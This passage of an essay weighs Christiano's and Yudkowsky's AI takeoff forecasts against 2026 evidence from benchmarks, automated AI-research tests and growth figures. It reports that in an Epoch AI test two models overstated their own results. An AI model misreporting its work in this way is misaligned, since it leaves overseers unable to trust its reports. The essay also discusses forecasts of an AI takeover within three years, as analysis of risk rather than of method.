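Epoch AI's capability index combines many benchmarks into one number, so a sudden rise on one test has little effect on it. That makes it a natural measure for someone who expects broad progress to be smooth, but it can miss differences that matter at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that the two models roughly tied on the index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher when Epoch AI's staff graded them by hand on tasks from the organization's own work. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task.

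### AI that does AI research

In 2021 Christiano expected that, well before any explosion, AI would reach the milestone of making people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. He said the next doubling of speed might take another six months, and the one after that three. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted study from November 2026 in which METR claimed that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Christiano meant the whole field, not one company. But if the study is right, something close to his milestone has arrived after several years of weaker coding assistants, much as he described.

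Yudkowsky allowed for weaker predecessors. He said one could always find some continuous step in the process, and that AI might be mediocre at improving itself only a month, or even an hour, before it was great at it. The dispute is about how long that interval lasts, and no one has yet seen AI become great at improving itself.

Current systems still seem to lack part of what research requires. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results don't show how much their ability to invent had improved. METR found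 a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations. Its employees judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports.

The tests show that AI still lacks judgement, but not whether it will acquire it gradually or suddenly. A gradualist can expect the 15% to become 30% and then 60% as models improve. But if judgement is the last part of research people still have to supply, research could speed up greatly when AI acquires it, even if all earlier progress was smooth.

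Forecasters who have seen all this still disagree widely. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026), Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Christiano is the best-known defender of gradual progress, and his warning is consistent with that view. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months for three years, they would grow about a thousandfold, from a week of work to about twenty years of it, without a single jump.

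### Has Christiano's test been triggered?

World output still grows by roughly 3% a year. It has not doubled over four years, let alone one, so neither side has won on Christiano's definition of takeoff. Christiano expected much faster growth before the most powerful systems arrive, while Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend until then. In the discussion of the Olympiad bet, Christiano gave more than a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Ordinary growth in 2026 is compatible with both views, since Christiano never said the fast growth would have started by now.

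It does leave somewhat less time for his test. If output grows by 3% in 2026, it would have to grow by about 25% a year for the next three years to double between the end of 2025 and the end of 2029. An AI takeover within the three years Christiano now worries about would therefore very probably come before any four-year doubling. In 2021 he told Yudkowsky that his prediction would be wrong if the most extreme changes came as early as 2025, because some of its assumptions would have failed. An early takeover could also make the economic forecast wrong, even if AI capabilities had followed a smooth curve, because factories and power lines take time to build.

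Even smooth progress all the way to superhuman AI wouldn't tell us how Ngo's bred monkeys would have fared. Language models learned from enormous amounts of text written by people who already had language, mathematics and science. The monkeys would have had to develop all of these without anyone to copy, which could have involved a sharp jump in difficulty that AI developers never faced.
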